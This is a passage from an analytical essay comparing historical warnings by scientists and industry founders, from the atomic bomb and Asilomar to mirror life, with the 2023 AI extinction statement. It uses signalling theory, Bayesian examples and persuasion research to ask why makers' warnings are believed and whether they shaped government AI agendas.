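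The scientists had more success once the bomb was public knowledge. In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let military officers run the new atomic energy commission under some circumstances. Scientists from the project came to Washington to oppose it and formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The League of Women Voters, farmers' groups and trade unions joined the opposition. Truman withdrew his support, and in August 1946 he signed an act that put atomic energy under civilian commissioners. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* credits the scientists with much of this outcome. They did not get the international control that Franck's committee had thought essential.

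### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

The biologists' warning began with a cancelled experiment. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer-causing genes, and he urged Berg to stop. Mertz gave up the project, and Berg suspended the work that winter. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy spliced DNA, and their method was simple enough for many laboratories to use.

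In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, Cohen and Boyer among them, published a letter in the journal Science. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

- Adding genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins to bacteria that did not already carry them.
- Linking the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

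They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never be done. Time's *Doomsday* found only one precedent for such self-policing, in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

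Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present, and most agreed that the research should resume under strict rules. The NIH issued the rules in July 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit (P4). Many experiments also required a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Members of Congress also proposed laws, but none passed.

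Critics think the scientists arranged this outcome for their own benefit. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but did not. Money was also involved. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter. Berg knew, but he worried that publicity about the patent would derail the safety discussions. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and the guidelines did not bind privately funded work. In 1977 university researchers in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene,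 broke the guidelines by using DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They carried on for weeks after they learned of the breach, although they eventually destroyed the clones.

Asilomar's defenders reply that the rules worked. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the guidelines still bind every institution with NIH funding and that private companies have complied voluntarily. The NIH also loosened the guidelines as experience showed that the early fears were greatly overstated, and Congress might have been slower to amend a law. *Pathogen Security*, a review of rules on dangerous microbes, makes the same case for flexibility and praises the scientists because they "avoided restrictive legislation", which is what the critics complain about.

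These replies address safety better than they address who should have decided. Even on safety they are not conclusive, because if the hazard was small, the guidelines were never tested against a large one. The rules did constrain the scientists, though. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so Genentech built an artificial insulin gene, which fell outside the guidelines because it contained no unknown animal DNA. Arthur Riggs, who helped to make it, later said the controversy had changed the plan.

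### A computer scientist and 116 founders

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer and software company Sun Microsystems, addressed the public rather than a government. In his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". He dated his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He thought the atomic scientists had lost control of events because they had not thought far enough ahead, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work, especially on machines that could copy themselves.

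In October 2000, Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight would be better than giving them up. Sun did not make self-copying machines, so Joy had little to lose by his proposal and no such work of his own to stop. Governments did not adopt Joy's proposal, and in 2003 Congress passed a law to expand American nanotechnology research.

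The warning of August 2017 looks more like that of 2023, because it came from company founders. IEEE Spectrum counted 116 founders from 26 countries. They included Elon Musk and two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman (Conn, 2017, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban on Killer Robots*). They wrote to the governments that belong to a United Nations treaty on inhumane weapons, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They said they felt "especially responsible" because others could repurpose their technology to make weapons that choose and attack targets without human control (Future of Life Institute, 2017, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*).

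A press release issued with the letter called for a ban, but the letter itself was more cautious, as the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) noted. The signatories asked governments to find a way to protect people from such weapons. They did not promise to refuse military work, and most would have lost little from a ban because they were warning about a use of their technology, not the products they sold. Diplomats had been due to start talks the day the letter came out, but the meeting had been cancelled because a few countries had not paid their dues. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted governments to begin negotiating a ban by the end of 2018. By 2025 the talks had produced non-binding principles but no treaty.

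### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism with all of these molecules reversed. Scientists had taken early steps towards making one when *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in Science in December 2024, warned against it. Its 38 authors feared that mirror bacteria could cause "pervasive lethal infections" in many plant and animal species, including humans. They thought making one was at least a decade away, according to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024).

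Some of the scientists who warned about mirror life had research of their own to lose. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell but had changed course by the time the paper appeared, Common Dreams reported. The scientists wanted nobody to create mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks, and they addressed funders, companies and policymakers as well as other scientists. A new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, has since joined them in organising discussions with institutions in several countries. In a later article for Think Global Health, some of the scientists wrote that self-restraint was "not enough" and that their concerns "must now turn into durable policy".

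### When did a warning count?

Warnings seem to have had the most effect when the people giving them controlled the next step and asked for something specific. Berg and his colleagues could defer the experiments themselves, and a biologist who read their letter knew exactly which ones to avoid. Adamala could stop building a mirror cell without anyone's permission. Franck and Szilard were just as specific, but once they had built the bomb, the decision to use it belonged to the army and the president. Joy asked whole fields to give up research that he mostly did not do himself. The founders who gave the 2017 warning could have refused to supply armies, but they asked diplomats to act.

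The campaign of 1945 and 1946 does not fit this pattern well. The physicists had no vote in Congress, yet they helped defeat the bill they opposed. By then they could speak in public, they had allies, and they already had a bill to oppose. Specific demands seem to have helped here too, but control was not necessary.

A simpler explanation may be that Berg succeeded because he asked for little. The moratorium covered two types of experiment and lasted about seven months, and most of the people affected depended on the same funder. This handful of cases also includes only famous ones. If Mertz had cancelled her experiment and no conference had followed, hardly anyone would know about it. Other scientists may have dropped dangerous projects without leaving a record.

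### What was new in 2023

The company heads who signed the extinction statement had more control over the next step than Franck or Joy, since they could decide whether to train a more powerful model. The statement did not call on them to hold back, and within seven months OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each released a newer model. Hassabis and Suleyman had also signed the 2017 letter, but there they warned about what armies might do with AI, while in 2023 they warned about AI itself.

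Boyer is the closest precedent, because he signed a warning about a technology and then founded a company to sell what it could make. But he signed before the company existed, when the warning required him to put off experiments, and Genentech later chose a method that avoided the hazard the guidelines were meant to contain. The Chicago physicists had also built something they feared, because they thought Germany might build it first, and they petitioned Truman after Germany's defeat had removed that reason. The AI executives still had rivals, some of whom signed the same statement, and they warned of extinction while competing to develop and sell the technology.

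## Why might a maker's warning be believed when an outsider's is not?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die drew laughter in the White House briefing room in March 2023. Two months later Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that raised the same possibility, and newspapers treated it as serious news. Their argument was much the same, but they sold AI systems, and there are four reasons why that might have made them easier to believe.

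Makers who call their own product dangerous seem to be speaking against their interest, so listeners may assume they mean it. They understand the technology and may know things that outsiders do not, such as how an unreleased model behaved in tests. Eminent people can also make a subject respectable, so that officials can take it up without being ridiculed.

These explanations apply to different people. A junior employee may have seen test results that Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher, had not. Bengio understood neural networks as well as anyone in industry, but he had no sales to lose by warning about them. A celebrity could make the subject respectable without knowing anything about it.

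### Speaking against one's own interest

American federal courts generally refuse to hear second-hand reports of what somebody said outside court. They make an exception when the speaker cannot testify and the remark was so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The same reasoning applies to a 1963 memo in which Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of a cigarette company, privately wrote that nicotine was addictive. He had every reason to hope that nicotine was harmless, so his remark is more convincing than the same remark from an anti-smoking campaigner.

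Political scientists have applied similar reasoning to advice. Calvert's *The value of biased information* (1985) modelled a rational decision maker relying on imperfect advisers. It concluded that, under some reasonable conditions, such a person should engage in "bolstering", listening selectively to advisers who lean the same way. This makes sense if only a surprise would change the decision. Myers's *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998) extended the point to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. A president inclined to go to war learns little when a known dove objects, because the dove would have objected anyway, but should worry if a known hawk objects.

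An official inclined to leave AI alone in 2023 was in a similar position. Yudkowsky had argued for years that the technology was dangerous, so his call for a halt was unsurprising. Companies usually ask for less regulation, so it was unusual for a chief executive to ask for licences.

But a speaker can make a surprising statement without giving anything up. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when sending them requires no sacrifice, whether they are true or false, and the listener cannot check them. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If the sender always wants a somewhat stronger action than the receiver would choose, the receiver learns to discount precise reports because the sender would exaggerate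 them. The sender can still say truthfully which of a few broad ranges the facts fall into. Crawford and Sobel showed that messages carry more information when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in one of the proofs but confirmed the theorem.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this applies to warnings. Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and an official sets the effort spent on it equal to the best estimate of the danger. An advocate who knows the true value always wants 0.1 more effort than the official would choose for it. The advocate can then credibly send at most two messages, "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. At exactly 0.3 the advocate wants an effort of 0.4, halfway between the official's responses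 to "low" (0.15) and "high" (0.65), so the two messages suit the advocate equally well. Above that point the advocate prefers "high".

Now suppose that a company always wants 0.1 less effort than the official. The dividing line moves to 0.7. When the company says "high", the official learns that the danger is between 0.7 and 1 and raises the effort to 0.85. When the advocate says "high", the official raises it only to 0.65. Neither of them loses anything by speaking, but the company's warning is more convincing because the official knows that the company would prefer a weaker response. If the company secretly wanted strict rules, perhaps because they would hurt its competitors more, its warning would deserve no more trust than the advocate's.

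Speakers can also back up their words with a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extended the model to speakers who combine cheap talk with a message that is costly to falsify. A person could send a costly signal by resigning from a well-paid job, and a company could send one by holding back a profitable model.

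### How much should a warning change someone's mind?

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate this. The odds a person should give to a claim after hearing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI poses a serious danger, or odds of 1 to 19. The table compares three speakers.

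| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advocate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7% | 1% |
| Maker who loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.02 | 44% | 4% |
| Maker who gains by sounding dangerous | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7% | 3% |

The advocate is only one and a half times as likely to warn when the danger is real, so a warning raises the listener's belief in the danger from 5 percent to about 7 percent. The maker who loses by warning does so 30 percent of the time when the danger is real and 2 percent of the time when it is not. That maker is 15 times as likely to warn when the danger is real, so its warning raises the listener's belief to about 44 percent. The maker who gains by sounding dangerous has the same likelihood ratio as the advocate, so its warning also raises the belief to only about 7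 percent.

Unlike a warning, a denial is weaker evidence when it comes from the maker than from the advocate. Makers who lose by warning mostly deny the danger whether or not it exists, so a denial from one lowers the listener's belief in the danger only to about 4 percent. A denial from the advocate would lower it to about 1 percent. People therefore had good reason to pay little attention to DuPont's reassurances about CFCs, even before anyone had measured the damage.

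The result depends heavily on the smallest number in the table, the 2 percent false-alarm rate for a maker who loses by warning. If that rate were 6 percent, the warning would raise belief to 21 percent instead of 44.

Listeners also have to guess which kind of maker they are hearing. If they think the two kinds equally likely, their belief reaches only 10 percent, much closer to 7 percent than to 44. When there is no danger, nearly all warnings come from makers who gain by them, so a listener has to allow for the strong possibility that the warning came from one of them. This much doubt about motive therefore removes most of a warning's value, which is why people have argued so hard over whether the AI warnings were marketing and whether they hurt the companies at all.

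A warning can even make people less worried. Listeners may think a company is more likely to boast that its product is dangerously powerful when the product is weak (a probability of 0.6) than when it is dangerous (0.4). If so, hearing the warning lowers their estimate of the chance that the product is dangerous from 5 percent to about 3 percent. In *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013) studied a similar effect in politics, where negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's good opinion. Others had attributed this to motivated reasoning, but Cohen et al. found scenarios in which it can arise in a model of rational decisions.

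Bayesian reasoning may roughly describe how people think, even though nobody does these sums while reading the news. In experiments, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) found that the content of an argument and the reliability of its source multiply each other's effect, as Bayesian reasoning predicts. So a strong argument gains more than a weak one from a reliable speaker.

### What the persuasion experiments found

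In a study by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, described in Macmillan's textbook of social psychology, people read articles on subjects such as whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription. Readers agreed more with an article if they thought it came from a medical journal than if they thought it came from a popular magazine. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) found that people discounted material from an untrustworthy source at first, but later forgot its source and came to accept it. An outsider's warning may therefore have more effect in the long run than its first reception suggests.

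Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested statements against interest in 1966. Participants read an interview with either a habitual criminal or a respected public official, who argued for either stricter or more lenient courts. The criminal persuaded nobody when he asked for leniency. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, about as persuasive as the official. Readers could not see what he had to gain from that argument, though they still did not admire him.

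Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken designed a subtler test in 1978, which Wood describes in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). Participants learned that the main employer in a small town in the American West was threatening to pollute a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. Participants then received part of a speech by a lawyer who was running for mayor and took the environmental side. Some learned that the lawyer had past ties to either industry or environmental groups. Others learned that his audience was either company workers or environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism.

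The researchers wanted to distinguish two reasons for doubting a speaker. Listeners may suspect a knowledge bias, meaning that the speaker's background has distorted their view of the facts, or a reporting bias, meaning that the speaker will not say what they really think. Participants thought the lawyer with an environmental past was sincere but biased, and the lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere. Both persuaded people less than a lawyer who took the same side despite his past or his audience. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, argued that psychologists had often confused bias with untrustworthiness, and that each affects persuasion separately.

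This distinction applies to the AI warnings. Someone could think Yudkowsky honest and still suspect that two decades of studying the dangers of AI had biased his judgement. Altman escaped that suspicion because his background was more likely to bias him the other way. But a wary listener could suspect him of telling worried senators what they wanted to hear, especially as he was more critical of regulation in Europe later that month.

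The follow-up experiment in Wood's thesis gives weaker support. She recruited 487 female psychology students, and 288 of them read two interviews with an invented student called Jim H. In the first he either defended free speech strongly or argued for limits on it, and a control group learned nothing of his views. In the second he discussed whether the campus should restrict pornography, and always disagreed with the reader. When his view of pornography did not fit his view of free speech, readers thought him less biased and gave more credit to the factual evidence. Their opinions barely differed between the groups, though. The overall effect was only marginally significant, and neither group that knew Jim's background differed from the control group. Wood's results section and discussion are also inconsistent about which group moved further. The experiment is reasonable evidence about how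 people judge bias, but poor evidence that this judgement changes their minds.

Later experiments on "reluctant testimony", which is evidence that a witness gives against their own interest, also included neutral speakers. Reluctant and neutral speakers were about equally persuasive, and both were more persuasive than biased ones. If this holds for AI, a chief executive's warning should persuade people more than a campaigner's but no more than a disinterested scientist's.

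Surprise may also affect how carefully people listen. Wood's readers remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he had surprised them than when they knew nothing about him. She suggested that once they had decided he was unbiased, they felt less need to study his reasons. An earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken had found the opposite, but its topics, which included the job market students would enter, mattered more to them. Petty, Fleming and colleagues reviewed the evidence for reduced attention but pointed out that surprise usually makes people think harder. They also noted that people who enjoy thinking examined the arguments in either case. The extinction statement contained no arguments, so anyone who accepted it because of the signatures had nothing else to examine.

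Each of these experiments used a single message, usually on a subject participants had little reason to care about. A closer test would show people the extinction statement with different names under it and see whom they believed.

### What makers know

Building a technology teaches people how it works in detail, but not necessarily what harm it will do. DuPont understood CFCs very well, but two university chemists foresaw what the gases would do to the ozone layer. Manhattan Project physicists were good at predicting how long other countries would need to build a bomb because that was a question about physics and engineering, but Oppenheimer and his colleagues did not claim the same competence in politics.

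AI researchers have a mixed record as forecasters. According to a Prospect essay on the AI warnings, some of the field's founders in the 1950s expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, and that machine could only play chess. Researchers have also been too cautious in their forecasts. The White House officials who set aside warnings about superintelligence in 2016 were also deferring to people who built AI.

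Expertise does not settle the present argument either, since Yann LeCun disagreed with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to support them. They argued that such scenarios can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. They left out books, blogs and other work that had not been peer reviewed, although they acknowledged that such work dominates the debate. Their criticism therefore applies to the academic literature and much less to any evidence the companies may hold.

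The best reason to listen to makers in particular is their evidence. A company sees a new model before anyone else does and can run tests that outsiders cannot. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. If a company published a dangerous test result and let independent experts repeat the test, listeners would no longer need to consider its motives.

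The extinction statement disclosed nothing of this kind. Signatories who had frightening evidence and wanted to be believed would have had a reason to publish it, so its absence is weak evidence that they had none. It is weak because a company may keep a result secret to protect its business, or because the details would help someone do harm.

### How much do many signatures add?

More than 350 people initially signed the extinction statement. Their agreement would have been very strong evidence if each had reached that conclusion independently. Ten advocates like the one in the table, each judging independently, would raise a listener's belief from 5 percent to 75 percent. If nine of them had adopted the tenth's opinion, belief should rise only to 7 percent, as it would after hearing one advocate.

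People seem to understand this to some extent. According to the Macmillan textbook, agreement on questions of fact makes us more confident when it comes from people unlike us than from people like us. Someone like us may agree out of friendship or because they learned the same mistaken information.

Many of the leading signatories knew one another well. Ilya Sutskever had been Hinton's doctoral student, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind together, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. The organisers had approached Hinton and other eminent scientists first, so most employees who signed probably knew who had already signed. None of this makes them wrong, and the circle was not unanimous, since LeCun, who had worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher, disagreed. But the 350 signatures are much weaker evidence than 350 independent judgements would be. Signatories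 from outside AI, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben, were not part of this circle, but they presumably relied on what the researchers had told them.

A list of signatures also includes only people who agreed. Finding out how common a view is among AI researchers would require surveying a representative sample, including those who ignored the organisers' email.

### Making the subject respectable

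The extinction statement might have changed what officials did without changing what they believed. An official who saw even a 5 percent chance of human extinction would already have had ample reason to hold a hearing, so officials may have been held back less by the low probability than by fear of sounding ridiculous.

Outsiders have particular trouble being believed because people also judge a speaker by the message. Collins (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship*, found that people trusted a source less after it made an unexpected claim. When a researcher from a small non-profit says that everyone will die, many listeners dismiss the prediction because they conclude that he is unreliable. Hinton had a long record of being right about neural networks, so people had more reason to keep listening when he said something strange. An official could then repeat the concern and cite him,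 and anyone who ridiculed it would also be ridiculing Hinton. Bareis and colleagues criticize the warnings but agree that well-known scientists have given them considerable legitimacy and media attention.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. It comes largely from how differently the open letter and Yudkowsky's prediction were received in the White House briefing room, and from Dan Hendrycks's account of why researchers had kept quiet. Officials' own accounts of why they had avoided the subject would be better evidence.

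A case from September 2026 fits this explanation less well. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Prospect asked why his posts had drawn so much attention when Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had published a whole book making the same argument the year before. Coxon was not eminent, so his own prestige can hardly be the reason, although Hinton soon called a colleague's estimate of the risk, greater than 10 percent, "not unreasonable". Prospect thought that people assumed the makers of a technology must know best. It also quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with industry insiders trusted and critics ignored. Prospect allowed, too, that Coxon's posts might have been the last straw for a public already uneasy about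 the speed of AI, in which case the timing mattered as much as the speaker.

Coxon, who had worked at two of the leading AI companies, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was in a good position to know what his colleagues believed, so his testimony is useful evidence that at least some of them were sincere, but much weaker evidence that they were right.

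## Did the makers' warnings put catastrophic AI risk on government agendas in 2023?

Governments began to discuss catastrophic risk from AI within months of the makers' warnings. In June 2023 the head of the United Nations told reporters that the loudest warnings about AI were coming from its developers. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. The order of events suggests that the warnings had an effect, but governments may also have been responding to ChatGPT, which became famous at the same time, and some had begun work on AI before the heads of the leading companies spoke out.

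### How issues reach an agenda

In a 1984 book about the American federal government, the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why officials take up a few issues and ignore most others. He thought that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately, and that policy changes when they come together. He rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, ask for solutions and pick the best. Researchers still use his theory, which *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains in detail.

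Officials have time for only a few problems. Attention to a problem can rise suddenly after a "focusing event", such as a disaster, but it may not last unless the event confirms a worry that people already had. Proposals develop much more slowly, as researchers, civil servants and lobbyists revise them for years, often before anyone in power wants them. A proposal is more likely to survive if it is workable, affordable and acceptable to the public and to politicians. Whether officials have a motive to act depends on politics, such as an election, a change in the public mood or pressure from interest groups.

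Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the brief period when all three line up, and "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend years promoting a proposal and wait for a window to open. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes visible entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists and advocates, from little-known ones, such as academics and analysts. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, and Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* takes this to mean that their surroundings matter more than what they do. The AI executives may have helped open a policy window or only used one that was already open.

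Kingdon's model is useful for sorting the evidence about 2023, but it cannot show that one event caused another, because its terms are flexible enough to fit almost any sequence of events afterwards. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later summaries of it, but only 334 that applied the model by the researchers' test. An earlier review had found that researchers who applied the model used the same terms without agreeing on what they meant.

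### Officials who credited the makers

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave the most direct testimony. He opened a press conference on false information online on 12 June 2023 by saying that the alarm bells over AI were deafening, and "loudest from the developers who designed it". He said these scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that "we must take those warnings seriously" (Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). He was almost certainly referring to the extinction statement, which had compared AI with nuclear war two weeks earlier.

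Edith Lederer of the Associated Press asked Guterres whether the UN should bring world leaders together. She said 350 top scientists, including AI's makers, had signed the extinction statement. Guterres said he would appoint scientific advisers within days, two of them experts on AI, and set up a separate high-level advisory body on AI after a summit in September. He would also welcome an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, although only member states could create one. The UN's full transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, includes his remark that the chief executive of OpenAI had recently met the UN's senior managers. He found it interesting that those at the front line of AI development were the first to call for regulation, but said it was not clear exactly what some of them meant.

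This is good evidence that the warnings reached the top of the UN and that Guterres used them to justify action, but weaker evidence that they changed his mind. He had told the General Assembly in 2017 that AI would have dramatic effects, and he had repeatedly called for a ban on autonomous weapons. An official who already wants to act has good reason to quote the developers, because opponents would find it hard to accuse them of hostility to technology. Guterres also said that generative AI must not distract people from the damage that digital technology was already doing, and he repeated the point when a reporter asked about the risk of catastrophe.

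The British government changed its tone earlier. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* reported that this was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged such a threat, and that his government had previously been generally positive about AI. Rappler's report of the meeting noted that as recently as March, Britain had planned to divide responsibility for AI among its existing regulators.

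Sunak met the company heads at Downing Street on 24 May, six days before the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, so that statement cannot explain what he said that day. The company heads might have persuaded him in person, but the joint statement from the meeting does not show who raised existential threats, and it was issued by the companies as well as the prime minister. This makes it weaker evidence than Guterres's answers to reporters, which were his own.

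Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concluded that the British government had changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis, in which people had come to see AI as a threat to humanity. She traced this fear to the release of prominent AI models in late 2022 and early 2023.

### What happened before and after

A list of dates helps to rule some explanations out.

| Date | Event |
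|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Britain publishes its plan for regulating AI; the Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter |
| April | Britain announces an AI taskforce |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 16 May | Altman testifies to the Senate |
| 19–21 May | Leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, discuss AI in Hiroshima |
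| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Britain announces a summit on AI safety |
| 12 June | Guterres cites the developers' warnings |
| 18 July | The UN Security Council holds its first debate on AI |
| 26 October | Guterres launches the UN advisory body |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
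| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |

The extinction statement did not cause several government steps on AI that came before it. By 24 May the British government had its taskforce, with an initial £100 million, and the G7 had agreed that AI safety needed international work. The White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October.

Britain announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement, which was probably too soon for the government to have both conceived and settled on it in that time. Wired-Gov's *AI governance must balance creativity with sensitivity*, a June 2023 comment, noted that the signatures had appeared just as Sunak was about to discuss Britain's role in international AI regulation with President Biden. His government seems to have wanted such a role already, because the joint statement of 24 May had described Britain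 as "well placed to lead" the international discussion.

Britain also convened the Security Council debate of 18 July. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, told the members that the creators of generative AI "themselves have warned" of potentially catastrophic and existential risks, and that ignoring these risks would be a dereliction of duty. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, also addressed the meeting.

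Guterres gave other reasons for urgency, though. He pointed out that ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months, and spent more of the speech on terrorism, cyberattacks and faked videos than on extinction. He also asked states to finish negotiating a treaty against autonomous weapons by 2026. He had wanted such a treaty long before ChatGPT, so in Kingdon's terms AI's sudden prominence gave him an occasion to press an existing proposal.

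The American executive order is harder to connect to the warnings. It required companies that trained the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, which resembles part of what Altman had asked for in May. But it also dealt at length with privacy, discrimination and workers' rights, which were already on the American agenda. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, a study of American AI policy accepted for publication in December 2022, Schiff found a striking level of attention to ethics. The order therefore seems to have added concern about dangerous capabilities to a policy programme that was under way.

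The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park is the clearest case of catastrophic AI risk on a government agenda. The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether caused deliberately or not, and agreed to meet again. This was a large change from 2016, when a White House committee thought that fears about superintelligent machines should have little effect on policy. The declaration did not mention extinction, and it also covered bias, privacy and fairness.

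Academic accounts differ on what prompted the summit. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticises one of the main arguments for existential risk, describes it as a meeting to address that risk. A European University Institute page presents the summit and the G7's work as responses to the rapid industrialisation of generative AI. Both accounts can be right, since British officials chose the summit's subject and the spread of the technology gave them a reason to hold it then.

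### ChatGPT and the other causes

Many researchers consider the product itself, ChatGPT, the main cause. In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) apply Kingdon's model and treat the launch of ChatGPT as the focusing event. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* similarly begins its study of the G7 process and the British summit with the controversies that ChatGPT provoked. In a summary of that article, she writes that governments acted amid hype, when people had both very high hopes and very great fears.

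British parliamentary debates support this account. Matt Warman, who opened a House of Commons debate on AI on 29 June 2023, said it was extraordinary that MPs had never before held a general debate on "the issue of our age", according to the parliamentary record. On 24 July the House of Lords debated advanced AI on a motion from Lord Ravensdale, who said that large language models had made the technology's progress clear and that questions of existential risk had "also resurfaced" (House of Lords' *Monday 24th July 2023* (2023)). A Lords committee had last made AI a prominent subject five years earlier, with a remit to consider its economic, ethical and social implications. University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* connects the committee's report to a £1 billion government deal to support the industry.

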